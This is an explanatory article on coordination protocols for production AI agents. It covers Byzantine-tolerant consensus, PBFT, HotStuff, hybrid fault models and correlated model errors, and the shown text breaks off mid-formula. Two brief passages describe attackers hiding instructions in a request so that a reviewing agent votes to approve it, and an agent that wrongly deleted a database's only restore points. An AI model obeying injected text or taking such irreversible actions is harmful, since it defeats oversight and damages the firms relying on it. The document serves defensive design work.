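# Choosing a coordination protocol for production AI agents by risk: Byzantine-tolerant consensus or simpler rules

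## What a coordination protocol does and what choosing one involves

An AI agent is a language model that uses instructions and tools to produce a judgment or take an action, such as approving a payment or changing a setting. A coordination protocol is a fixed procedure for turning the outputs of several agents into one decision. It can be a simple vote count. A more elaborate option is Byzantine-tolerant consensus, a family of protocols from distributed computing that keep honest participants in agreement even when some others send false information. Firms that run agents in production have to choose from this range. If the protocol is too weak, one faulty agent can move money, but a stronger protocol than the decision needs wastes time and model calls.

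The usual reason for asking several agents is that a lone agent is a single point of failure. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) names this problem along with hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods. Firms also carry over habits from managing people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for Australia's industry department, mentions the separation of duties, under which nobody may both start and approve a consequential action. Different reviewers also look for different faults. *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026), from Santander's AI Lab, describes high-stakes systems as assemblies of verifiers, optimisers and cost models whose judgments some rule has to combine.

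Such arrangements are still uncommon. When Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, online marketplaces, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that many organisations had several agents but few connected them by design. When a router agent passes a query to a specialist, often only one of the two is active at a time. So the practical question for many firms is whether to add a second opinion at all.

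Take a payments firm whose agents face three decisions:

- (a) A customer asks for a 20-dollar refund.
- (b) A request arrives to widen the access rights of a service account (a login that programs use), and it looks like nothing the agents have handled before.
- (c) The firm's agents and another company's agents must agree on a large transfer, and neither side controls the program that counts the votes.

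### The protocols, from cheapest to dearest

| Protocol | How it reaches a decision | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent's output becomes the action. | An honest agent that is usually right |
| Single agent plus external check | A rule engine, an executed test or a human reviewer must pass the output before it takes effect. | A test that does not rest on agents agreeing |
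| Majority vote | Several agents answer, and the answer that more than half of them give wins. | Agents that are mostly honest and mostly right |
| Supermajority | The same count, with a higher bar, often two-thirds. | Enough agreement to clear the bar |
| Unanimity or veto | The action goes ahead only if every agent approves, or if no agent with a veto objects. | No agent that objects to everything |
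| Debate with a judge | Agents exchange arguments for some rounds, and a further agent reads them and decides. | A sound judge |
| Crash-tolerant replication | Several copies of a program keep one ordered record and carry on when a minority of them stops. | Copies that stop rather than lie |
| Byzantine-tolerant consensus | Participants cross-check each other's messages until enough of them match to rule out conflicting decisions. | A limit on the number of liars |

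The order is approximate, since a long debate among large models can use more compute than a consensus protocol that carries only short votes. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) describes a framework in which agents discuss for three rounds, write final answers and then vote. Three agents produce nine discussion messages, three answers and three ballots, a total of fifteen model outputs, where a single agent needs one. Replacing the three ballots with one judge's decision reduces the total to thirteen.

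Crash-tolerant replication and Byzantine-tolerant consensus also do a different job from the voting rules. They give every participant the same record but don't determine how to weigh the opinions in it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which gave the field its name, treats these as two steps. Its generals surround a city and must settle on one plan although some of them are traitors. An algorithm first gives all the loyal generals the same list of opinions, and each of them then applies the same rule to it, such as a majority vote. An engineer who picks Byzantine-tolerant consensus therefore still has to pick a voting rule.

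The word "consensus" causes confusion because it has two meanings. In work on language models, it mostly means that agents talk until enough of them agree. In Kaesberg's consensus protocols, each agent reads the previous answer and agrees or disagrees, and the discussion stops once 50%, 66% or all of the agents agree. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of agents debating legal questions, contrasts this with voting, which keeps each agent's reasoning independent until the final count. In distributed computing, a consensus protocol guarantees agreement despite a limited number of faulty participants, a guarantee that talking until most agents agree doesn't provide. Some of these protocols tolerate only participants that stop, while others also tolerate participants that lie.

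### Faults, safety and liveness

Every guarantee depends on which faults the designers planned for. A participant with a crash fault stops responding but never sends a wrong message. Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) uses a stricter version, the fail-stop failure, in which the other participants can also detect that it has stopped. A participant with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including lying, colluding with others and equivocating (telling different participants different things in the same round).

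Byzantine behaviour can result from software bugs and hardware failures as well as attacks, as Canini notes in a university lecture on the subject. An agent that runs on a language model can also be manipulated through the text it reads. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026), a proposal for reviewing the changes that agents make to cloud systems, describes attackers who hide instructions in the request under review. The reviewing agent has to read the request to judge it, and the hidden text can steer it to vote for approval.

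Equivocation causes harm when participants rely on what they hear from one another. If one honest program, a trusted collector, gathers all the votes and announces the result, a lying agent can still cast a bad vote but cannot leave two honest participants with different counts. According to *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), work on groups of language models normally assumes such a coordinator or assumes that all participants act in good faith. The payments firm can run its own collector for the refund and the access request. It cannot do this for the transfer, because whichever company hosted the collector could misreport the count.

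A group has n participants, of which at most f are Byzantine, and f/n is the adversary fraction. The quorum is the number of matching votes that a protocol requires before a decision counts. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), for example, describes a protocol that needs at least 3f + 1 participants. A client sends a request to a service that runs as several replicas, and accepts a result once f + 1 of them return the same one. Since at most f replicas are faulty, at least one honest replica must have returned that result.

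A protocol should provide safety, meaning that no bad or conflicting decision comes out, and liveness, meaning that some decision eventually does. A larger quorum improves safety but weakens liveness. With five agents and a simple majority, two hostile agents can push a bad transfer through if one honest agent approves it by mistake. Under unanimity, all three honest agents would have to make that mistake, but a single hostile agent could block every transfer.

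Honest agents can produce the same blockage. De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz had six specialist reviewing modules, three running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three on GPT-4, assess six technical proposals that had already met a set of hard requirements. When acceptance had to be unanimous, the group accepted none of them, because at least one module objected to each. When the researchers averaged the modules' scores and set a pass mark of 0.6, the group accepted all six. The researchers ran each rule only once, so the results illustrate the two extremes but don't show how often either would occur.

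A designer must also decide what happens when the agents reach no decision. Kaesberg's voting protocols use the first agent's answer once the rounds run out. That is harmless on a benchmark, where some answer is better than none, but for a payment it would let a single agent decide whenever the group could not agree. Lamport and colleagues chose a cautious default for their own problem, in which a lieutenant who receives no order retreats.

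### The same decision and the right decision

Participants can all hold the same decision and still be wrong. Lamport and colleagues separated agreement from correctness at the outset. Their condition A requires all loyal generals to adopt the same plan. Condition B requires that a few traitors cannot cause the loyal generals to adopt a bad plan, which they call "hard to formalize" because it requires defining a bad plan. They argue that a majority vote meets condition B well enough, since a few traitors can change the result only when loyal generals are almost evenly split, and in that case neither plan counts as bad. That argument works for battle tactics but fails for the payments firm, where a request is either fraudulent or not, however evenly the honest agents are split.

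Designers of distributed systems could mostly leave the second question to others. Castro and Liskov point out that their safety property does not stop a faulty client from writing garbage into a shared file, which every replica will then store. They rely on access control to limit the damage. The gap is wider with agents. In an example from He and Yu, an agent with orders to free disk space finds a directory named "active", takes it for backups still in progress, and deletes it. The directory held the database's only working restore points. The command was well formed and the agent had permission to run it, so a consensus protocol would have carried it out on every machine.

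Castro and Liskov's protocol also requires deterministic replicas, a technical condition that language-model agents may not meet. The same state and request must always give the same result, so a replica that deviates from the others is faulty. Two honest language-model agents with identical instructions can disagree, so a dissenting vote doesn't prove a fault. A consensus protocol can replicate the record of the votes, but not the judgment that produced them.

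In classical protocols an accepted value is permanent, but the agents examined in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) often revised their answers after reading their peers' reasoning, so agreement might not last. This is why the definition of a coordination protocol includes the word "fixed". *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that agents guided only by prompts could fail to agree even where theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm would succeed, and that wrapping them in a classical algorithm restored agreement on fully connected networks. Ordinary program code should therefore count the votes and close the round.

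Even when a protocol counts votes perfectly, honest agents can make the same mistake because they share a model, data, a prompt or a tool (a common-cause error). More votes from similar agents help little, but an external check can catch the error because its result does not depend on the agents agreeing.

### What the choice depends on

The first input is risk, which is the probability of a wrong action multiplied by the damage it would do, with extra weight if nobody can undo the action. Reid and colleagues assess risk by likelihood and severity, as is standard, and note that an organisation may accept a higher failure rate where the harm is minor. For infrastructure changes, He and Yu build a finer score from how much of the system a change can touch, the privilege it involves, its irreversibility, the sensitivity of the data and the uncertainty of the monitoring. The idea that stakes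 should determine the protocol is much older than language models. Schneider advised that life-critical systems should tolerate Byzantine failures, and thought fail-stop assumptions sufficient for most other applications.

The adversary fraction is harder to determine, because a firm has to assume it in advance. It also depends on what counts as one participant. Castro and Liskov assume that replicas fail independently, and recommend giving them different software, passwords and administrators so that the assumption holds under attack. If five agents run on one model and read the same poisoned request, an attacker who compromises one may well compromise all five, raising the fraction from zero to 100% at once.

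Task novelty is the distance between a task and the cases on which the firm measured its agents' error rates. The more novel the task, the less reliable the probability in the risk estimate. Reid and colleagues observe that agents do best in software engineering, where programs can check the output and errors surface quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where only a qualified person can verify the result. Direct measures of novelty are scarce, but task classes can serve as a rough substitute. *Dynamic Coordination Strategy Selection for Enterprise Multi-Agent Systems* (Tuan, 2026) sorts business tasks into five such classes, ranging from structured compliance checks to novel design.

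Given these inputs, a firm trades off robustness, latency and cost. Robustness is the degree to which decisions stay correct and consistent, and still get made, when some agents fail or lie. Latency is the time from request to decision, and cost is the money spent on model calls, machines and human attention. Latency and cost do not always rise together. Five agents voting in parallel cost about five times as much as one but take only as long as the slowest, while each round of debate adds to both latency and cost. In He and Yu's own test on 500 invented infrastructure changes, a varied panel of reviewing agents approved 0.3% of the unsafe changes, against 18.5% for a single reviewer, and the review added a median of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds depending on the level of risk. The safety figures exclude ambiguous changes, for which a firm would most want a second opinion.

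The three decisions at the payments firm differ on every input. Refunds are familiar, and the loss on each is capped. If a single agent wrongly approved two requests in a hundred (an invented rate), the expected loss would be 40 cents per request, so a protocol that added more than 40 cents to the cost of each decision would cost more than the losses it prevented. The same calculation isn't possible for the access request, because the request is novel and its error rate is unknown. The damage could extend to anything the account can reach. An administrator can withdraw the rights later but can't undo what somebody has already done with them.

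For the transfer, the amount at stake is known, but the adversary fraction is hard to estimate. If each company supplies half of the agents and one company turns dishonest, the fraction is one half, which is more than the 3f + 1 requirement allows. The companies would have to bring in other participants or agree on a third party to count the votes before any choice of protocol could help.

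## What the mathematics of Byzantine agreement guarantees

The payments firm could not use a consensus protocol for its large transfer because such protocols need at least 3f + 1 participants to tolerate f Byzantine ones. This bound comes from a proof about three participants. It applies when participants have no vote counter they all trust and either cannot sign their messages or cannot rely on a known time limit for delivery.

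### One liar among three

Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to a single order. A commander sends it to two lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. Loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey the one he sent. The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport what he received.

Suppose a loyal commander orders both lieutenants to attack, but Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that he was ordered to retreat. Lieutenant 1 must still attack, because the commander is loyal. Likewise, if a loyal commander orders both to retreat and Lieutenant 1 falsely reports an order to attack, Lieutenant 2 must retreat.

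If the commander is the traitor instead, he can order Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat. Both lieutenants then report their orders truthfully to each other. Lieutenant 1 would see the same messages if the commander were loyal and his colleague were lying, so he attacks. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 retreats. The two loyal lieutenants have done opposite things, so no procedure can protect three participants against one liar. Further rounds of messages don't help as long as the traitor keeps to his story. Lamport and his co-authors warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, but *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) had already given the rigorous proof.

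The limit also applies to larger groups. Suppose a protocol let six participants tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then run it by each simulating two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two simulated participants, which the protocol tolerates, so the three generals would have a solution already proved impossible. The same argument applies to any group of 3f participants with f traitors, so tolerating f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants.

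Approximate agreement requires as many participants as exact agreement. Lamport and colleagues consider an attack time that loyal lieutenants must match only to within ten minutes. If three generals, one of them a traitor, could manage that, the commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and the lieutenants could work out an exact order from the approximate times. Exact agreement is impossible in that case, so approximate agreement is too. The same minimum applies to agents that exchange risk scores instead of yes-or-no votes.

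With four participants, one extra round of messages is enough to tolerate one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays what he received to the other two, and each takes the majority of his three values. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still each hold two true copies of the order. If the commander sent conflicting orders, all three lieutenants hold the same three values and reach the same result, with retreat as the default when there is no majority. This takes nine messages. Seven participants with two traitors need another round of relaying, which raises the total to 156 messages for a single order.

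### Signatures and time limits

A digital signature prevents a traitor from misreporting what somebody else sent. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the two can exchange the signed orders and see that only the commander could have produced both. They then apply the same rule to the same pair of orders and reach the same decision. With signatures, the protocol of Lamport and colleagues ensures that all loyal lieutenants follow the same order, however many traitors there are.

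A vote needs more than that, at least 2f + 1 participants, because the honest opinions must still outnumber the false ones once everybody holds the same list. Pease and colleagues give the same number as sufficient with signatures. A signature doesn't show that the signer's judgment is sound. An agent that has obeyed hidden instructions in a request will still sign its bad vote with a valid key.

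In both the signed and the unsigned protocol, participants must know when to stop waiting for a message. Lamport and his co-authors assume that a participant can detect a missing message, which in practice requires a known maximum delay and roughly synchronised clocks. If a message is late, one lieutenant may act on it after another has fallen back on the default. Castro and Liskov consider this reliance on timing dangerous under attack, because it is generally easier to slow down an honest machine until the others treat it as faulty than to take it over.

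At the other extreme, a network may have no limit on delays, and then no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one participant may fail. Fischer and colleagues proved this, and *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, 1987) builds on their result. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) studies the intermediate case, in which delays have a limit, but the participants don't know it in advance or it starts to hold only at some unknown time. Partial synchrony is a fair description of the internet, and of services that usually answer in seconds but occasionally take minutes.

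The table gives the smallest group that can tolerate f faults. The figures come from Dwork and colleagues, except for the majority-vote condition, which follows from the argument above.

| Type of fault | Known limit on delays | Partial synchrony |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | One survivor is enough | 2f + 1 |
| Byzantine, signed messages | No minimum honest share to pass on an order; 2f + 1 to hold a majority vote | 3f + 1 |
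| Byzantine, unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 |

Signatures stop lowering the bound once delays become uncertain. The reason lies in how the sets of voters behind two decisions overlap.

### Quorum intersection

Under partial synchrony, participants cannot tell whether a silent participant has failed or is only slow. If up to f of the n participants may be faulty, a protocol cannot wait for more than n − f votes, because the other f may never arrive. But the f silent participants may all be honest and slow, in which case the votes received may include false ones from all f faulty participants.

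Two conflicting decisions would each need a quorum of n − f votes. The two quorums have 2(n − f) members between them, but there are only n participants, so at least n − 2f participants belong to both. Only a liar would vote for both decisions, so conflicting decisions are impossible if the overlap contains at least one honest participant. Since at most f participants lie, this is guaranteed when n − 2f > f, or n > 3f. At n = 3f + 1, the quorum is 2f + 1 and the overlap is at least f + 1.

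With four participants and one liar, the quorum is three, and any two quorums share at least two members. With three participants, the quorum could be only two. One honest participant and the liar could then approve a transfer to one account, while the other honest participant and the same liar approved a transfer to another. Signed votes would later prove that the liar had voted twice, but both transfers could already have gone out, because each honest participant had to act without waiting for the other, which might have crashed.

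Participants that can only crash never vote twice, so any two quorums need to share only one member. This means n − 2f must be at least 1, which gives 2f + 1 participants and quorums of f + 1. With only 2f participants, the group could split into two halves that receive no messages from each other. Each half would treat the other as crashed and decide alone. Dwork and colleagues use this kind of split in their proof. To survive two faults, a firm needs five copies of a program if they can only crash and seven if they can also send false messages.

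### What a trusted collector changes

The 3f + 1 bound assumes that participants learn the votes from one another. With a trusted collector, a hostile agent can't send different votes to different agents, so it can only cast a bad vote or withhold it. If at most f of 2f + 1 agents are hostile, at least f + 1 are honest, and if they agree they outvote the hostile ones. Three agents with a trusted collector can therefore withstand one hostile agent, while the 3f + 1 bound would require four.

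This argument fails if the honest agents disagree, as when one mistaken approval let two hostile agents out of five push through a bad transfer. Each honest mistake moves a vote from the correct side to the hostile side, so a group needs 2f + 2e + 1 agents to tolerate f hostile agents and e honest mistakes. Tolerating two hostile agents and one honest mistake therefore requires seven agents.

The honest agents must also judge the same request. According to Lamport and colleagues, a majority vote is reliable only if all the working processors use the same input, and a faulty sensor can give different processors different values. Similarly, a customer could send each agent a slightly different version of a claim. A trusted collector can prevent this by being the one that sends the request to all the agents.

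The same reasoning applies to the client in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), Castro and Liskov's protocol. The client can trust its own count of the replies, so it needs only f + 1 that match. PBFT still requires 3f + 1 replicas because they must first agree on the order of the requests.

Byzantine-tolerant consensus removes the need to trust the vote counter, but it doesn't improve the votes themselves. A firm that runs both the agents and the counter, and would accept the counter's log in any dispute, gains little from it. If the only worry is that the counter might stop, crash-tolerant copies will keep it running with fewer machines than Byzantine tolerance requires. Byzantine tolerance is more useful when whoever runs the counter could gain from a false result, as in the transfer between two companies, or when an intruder on a single machine could change the outcome.

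The agents that judge a request can also be separate from the programs that record their votes. Suppose 2f + 1 agents sign their votes and send them to 3g + 1 ordinary programs, of which at most g are Byzantine. The programs agree on one list of votes, and each counts it the same way. To tolerate one hostile agent and one compromised program, the firm would need three agents and four programs, and only the agents would make model calls.

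The numbers f and g measure different dangers. Hidden text in a request can corrupt an agent's judgment, but the agent still cannot equivocate if ordinary code sends its vote once and in the same form to every recipient. To cause equivocation, an attacker would have to take over the machine that sends the messages. This design follows from the proofs, but the proofs don't establish how often either kind of attack succeeds.

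### PBFT step by step

PBFT keeps 3f + 1 replicas of a service in the same state. One replica is the primary, which proposes the order of requests, and the rest are backups. The period under one primary is a view. After a client sends a request to the primary, the replicas go through three phases:

1. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request a sequence number and announces the pairing to every backup. A backup accepts it only if the signatures are valid and it has not already accepted a different request under that number in the same view.
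2. **Prepare.** Each backup tells all the other replicas which request it accepted. A replica treats the request as prepared once it holds the request, the primary's announcement and 2f matching messages from different backups. At least 2f + 1 replicas then stand behind the pairing, so by quorum intersection no other request can prepare under the same number in that view.
3. **Commit.** Each replica that has prepared the request says so to all the others. Once a replica has 2f + 1 matching commit messages, counting its own, Castro and Liskov let it execute the request and reply to the client.

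The prepare phase settles the order of requests within one view, and the commit phase preserves that order when the primary fails. Without the commit phase, a replica could execute a request based on messages that few other replicas had received. A new primary with no record of that request could then assign its sequence number to a different one.

A view change replaces a primary that has stopped or is misbehaving. Each backup starts a timer when it receives a request. If the timer runs out before the request is executed, the backup stops taking part in the view and sends every replica a view-change message, with proof of the requests it has prepared since the last checkpoint. The next replica in line takes over once it has valid view-change messages from 2f others. It proposes the prepared requests again under their old numbers, fills any gaps with requests that do nothing, and includes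 the view-change messages so the backups can repeat its work.

A request that any honest replica has executed cannot get lost when the primary is replaced. At least f + 1 honest replicas must have prepared the request, and the new primary collects evidence from 2f + 1 replicas, including itself. These two sets add up to one more than the group's 3f + 1 replicas, so at least one honest replica belongs to both and passes the request on.

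In PBFT, a single faulty backup cannot force a view change, because that takes at least f + 1 replicas. It can cause one when it becomes primary, but the role rotates, so there can be at most f faulty primaries in a row. Replicas double their timeout after each failed attempt, so it eventually exceeds the network's actual delays unless those delays keep growing too. Slow messages can delay a decision but cannot cause conflicting decisions.

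In the normal case, the primary sends n − 1 pre-prepare messages, each of the n − 1 backups sends n − 1 prepare messages, and each of the n replicas sends n − 1 commit messages. Excluding client traffic, the total is 2n(n − 1), or 24 messages for four replicas, 84 for seven and 180 for ten. These are short messages between programs, and none requires a model call. Five or six replicas would send 40 or 60 messages and still tolerate only one faulty replica. Castro and Liskov advise against using more than 3f + 1 replicas because the extra ones slow the protocol without adding resilience.

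The protocol can also handle judgments on which honest replicas may differ. The primary can collect signed values from the backups, attach 2f + 1 of them to the request, and run the three phases on the request and values together. Every replica then applies the same calculation, such as the median, to those values. Up to f of the values may be false, but the median cannot fall outside the range of the honest ones.

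PBFT's method can make a vote among agents less tolerant of honest mistakes. If two of seven agents are hostile, a trusted collector that receives all seven votes can tolerate one honest mistake, because the correct answer still wins by four votes to three. Under PBFT's method, the primary forwards only five votes, which may include both hostile ones, and a single honest mistake then gives the wrong answer three votes out of five. A dishonest primary could deliberately choose five votes that produce this result.

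PBFT also does not keep data confidential. Any faulty replica can leak what it sees, and each replica needs to read a request to execute it efficiently. Spreading a decision over four organisations therefore exposes the customer's data in four places, even though it protects the vote count.

### HotStuff and the cost of larger groups

PBFT's message count grows with the square of the number of replicas because every replica sends messages to every other. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) describes a protocol in which replicas send their votes only to a leader. The leader combines votes from n − f replicas into a quorum certificate and sends it to all of the replicas. A threshold signature keeps the certificate short by merging those replicas' signatures into one.

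The leader gathers votes, but the replicas don't have to trust it. It cannot forge a certificate because it lacks the other replicas' keys. It also cannot obtain certificates for two conflicting proposals in one view, because the two quorums would share an honest replica, which votes only once. A bad leader can stall, but the replicas then move on to the next one.

Basic HotStuff reaches a decision after three rounds of voting and a final announcement. This takes 8(n − 1) messages, including those that replicas send to enter a new view.

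| Replicas | Byzantine replicas tolerated | PBFT messages | HotStuff messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 7 | 2 | 84 | 48 |
| 10 | 3 | 180 | 72 |
| 100 | 33 | 19,800 | 792 |

With four replicas, HotStuff saves no messages over PBFT. It also takes longer if messages travel at the same speed, because it needs seven sequential message steps from the leader's proposal to execution, compared with three for PBFT. A pipelined version uses each round of voting for several successive proposals, which raises the number of decisions per second but doesn't shorten the wait for any one of them. A firm whose agents make occasional decisions in groups of four or seven has little reason to prefer HotStuff on message count alone.

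The saving is larger when leaders fail. Yin and colleagues count authenticators, the signatures and authentication codes that replicas receive and have to check. Replacing a leader in PBFT requires a number of authenticators that grows with the cube of the group's size, while in HotStuff the number grows in proportion to the group's size. Doubling the group therefore multiplies the number by eight in PBFT and by two in HotStuff.

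The third round of voting makes the simpler handover possible. With only two rounds, an honest replica could commit itself to a certificate that the next leader had never seen, and then reject that leader's proposal. With unlucky timing and one faulty replica, this could happen in every view. The third round ensures that at least f + 1 honest replicas have voted for the proposal behind a certificate before any honest replica commits itself to that certificate. Any n − f messages to the next leader will include one from that group, so the leader can build on the most recent certificate it receives. HotStuff still requires 3f + 1 replicas, because reducing communication doesn't change the quorum argument.

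### Pricing faults separately

The 3f + 1 bound assumes that any faulty participant can do anything. A hybrid fault model distinguishes kinds of fault and gives each its own weight in the bound. *Basilic* (Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of faulty participant. A deceitful participant sends conflicting messages to split the group but otherwise follows the protocol. A benign participant never sends conflicting messages, but it may crash, send outdated messages or send nonsense that the others discard. A Byzantine participant may do anything, including sending conflicting messages and then falling silent.

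With t Byzantine, d deceitful and q benign participants, consensus under partial synchrony is possible only if

n > 3t + d + 2q.

The formula follows from two limits on the voting threshold h, the number of participants a protocol must hear from before it moves on. h must be greater than (n + d + t)/2 to prevent conflicting decisions, because d + t participants may vote for both sides. It can be at most n − q − t if the protocol is to reach a decision, because q + t participants may stay silent. A suitable h exists only when the lower limit is below the upper one, and rearranging that condition gives the formula. With no deceitful or benign faults, the formula reduces to 3t + 1. With only benign faults, it reduces to 2q + 1, the familiar number for crashes.

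Deceitful participants count only once in the bound because their signatures identify them. In Basilic, the class of protocols that meets this bound, participants forward the signed messages they receive. Two conflicting messages from one sender prove fraud, so the honest participants remove the sender from the group, lower the threshold by one and continue. An attacker who relies on equivocation can therefore delay agreement but cannot prevent it.

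Under the ordinary bound, ten participants tolerate three faults of any kind. Under the hybrid model, they can tolerate five if one participant is Byzantine, two are deceitful and two are benign, since 3 + 2 + 4 = 9, which is less than 10. The threshold must then be 7, the only whole number above 6.5 and at most 7. If one of the two deceitful participants also goes silent after lying, it counts as Byzantine, the sum becomes 6 + 1 + 4 = 11, and the guarantee no longer holds.

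A designer can also set the threshold to suit the faults they expect. If none of the ten participants is fully Byzantine, a threshold of 6 tolerates one deceitful and four benign participants, which suits machines inside one data centre. A threshold of 9 tolerates seven deceitful participants but only one benign participant, which suits an open network where members can profit from fraud and have reason to stay online.

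The hybrid model is more hopeful for the transfer between two companies, but it allows consensus only if a dishonest company would rather cheat than obstruct. If each company runs five of the ten participants and one company cheats, its five deceitful participants are within the bound. If that company withholds its messages instead, its five participants count as benign, 2q equals 10, and the group can no longer guarantee a decision. A company that has come to regret the transfer may well prefer to obstruct.

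If Basilic's guarantee fails and two honest participants reach different decisions, all honest participants can eventually identify at least 2h − n of the culprits, or four when n is ten and h is seven. Between companies, this evidence could support a contractual claim. Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove a looser bound, n > 2t + d + q, for eventual consensus, in which participants may disagree for a while before they converge. Eventual consensus may be enough for a ledger that its members can correct, but it is poorly suited to irreversible payments.

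All three categories concern messages that threaten agreement or delay a decision. He and Yu (2026) point out in *The Honest Quorum Problem* that an agent can follow the protocol perfectly and still approve an invalid action. This failure does not fit neatly under either "deceitful" or "benign". To be cautious, a designer can count such an agent as Byzantine, but each agent counted this way adds three to the number that n must exceed.

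## Why agreement among honest agents can still be wrong

A vote corrects mistakes that honest agents make separately, but not a mistake they all make together. Whether a firm needs to count every mistaken agent as Byzantine therefore depends on which kind of mistake its honest agents make.

### Separate mistakes and shared ones

The case for voting rests on the Condorcet jury theorem. If each juror is right more than half the time and jurors err independently, the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the jury grows. Under these conditions, if five agents each erred on 4% of requests, their majority would be wrong only if at least three erred on the same request, which would happen in 0.06% of cases.

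Agents can also share a cause of error, such as an outdated document that they all consult or a gap in their models' training data. If such a cause misleads every agent at once in 1% of cases, and each agent still errs independently with a probability of 4% in the other 99%, a single agent is wrong in 1% + 99% × 4% = 4.96% of cases. A majority of five is wrong in 1% + 99% × 0.06% = 1.06% of cases.

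| Agents voting | Wrong majority, independent errors only | Wrong majority, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4.96% |
| 3 | 0.47% | 1.46% |
| 5 | 0.06% | 1.06% |
| 7 | 0.008% | 1.01% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1% |

Going from one agent to five removes almost four-fifths of the errors. Going from five to seven removes only about a twentieth of the remaining errors, because the common cause already accounts for roughly 94% of them. Requiring unanimity doesn't help either, because when all the agents make the same mistake, they all approve the bad request.

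*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a more general version of the argument. If each of N agents is right with probability p, and the average correlation between any two agents' results is ρ, the share of correct votes has a variance of

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If the votes are uncorrelated, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the share of correct votes settles at p and the majority is right. A positive correlation keeps the variance from falling below p(1 − p)ρ. Dividing N by 1 + (N − 1)ρ gives the number of independent votes that would produce the same variance. In the example above, the correlation is about 0.19, so seven agents are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about five.

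The average correlation between agents' errors can still mislead, because it doesn't show how often all of them fail together. Suppose three agents assess 100 requests, each is wrong on four of them, and each pair shares exactly one mistake. If all three agents share the same mistake, a majority vote fails once, and so does a rule requiring unanimity. If each pair shares a mistake on a different request, a majority vote fails three times and the unanimity rule never fails. The error rates and pairwise overlaps are the same in both cases, so a firm has to measure how many of its agents fail at the same time as well as how often any two do.

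### How often models make the same mistake

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write their own versions of the same program and the system compares the outputs, on the assumption that different teams will make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986. As He and Yu recount, separately produced versions could fail together, which undermined the assumption that their failures were independent.

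Language models have more in common than separately written programs do. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) treats independence between models as an idealisation, because models trained on overlapping data share biases.

The largest measurement comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It compares the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random guessing among the wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

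Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture agreed more on their errors, which explains some of this overlap. More accurate models also agreed more. On Helm, one standard deviation of extra accuracy in either model was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for a shared developer. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but these results give little reason to expect those models to agree less on the mistakes that remain.

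Kim and colleagues also found that a model judging other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A judge that reads the agents' debate is therefore a poor substitute for an external check, particularly if it comes from the same developer as the agents.

A hiring simulation shows how shared judgment weakens separate reviews. Each of 20 firms ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about 20% got none. Reviewers with similar judgment could likewise all miss a fraud that a payments firm expects at least one of them to notice.

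Whether mistaken agents give the same wrong answer matters most when several wrong answers are possible. In an approve-or-reject decision, any two mistaken agents automatically agree, so the firm needs to know how often they err on the same request. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, measured this with 12 models and 4,183 medical examination questions. They turned each question into two true-or-false questions, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer.

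Their statistical model gives each language model a hidden score on every question. Part of the score reflects a difficulty that all the models share, part belongs to the individual model, and the model errs if the total falls below a threshold. The correlation between these hidden scores averaged 0.55. It was roughly 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families. (Hidden scores correlate more strongly than the errors themselves, so these figures are not comparable with the 0.19 in the earlier example.)

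Turkmen and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of such models, all with error rate ε and correlation ρ, would still be wrong with probability

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε)/√ρ),

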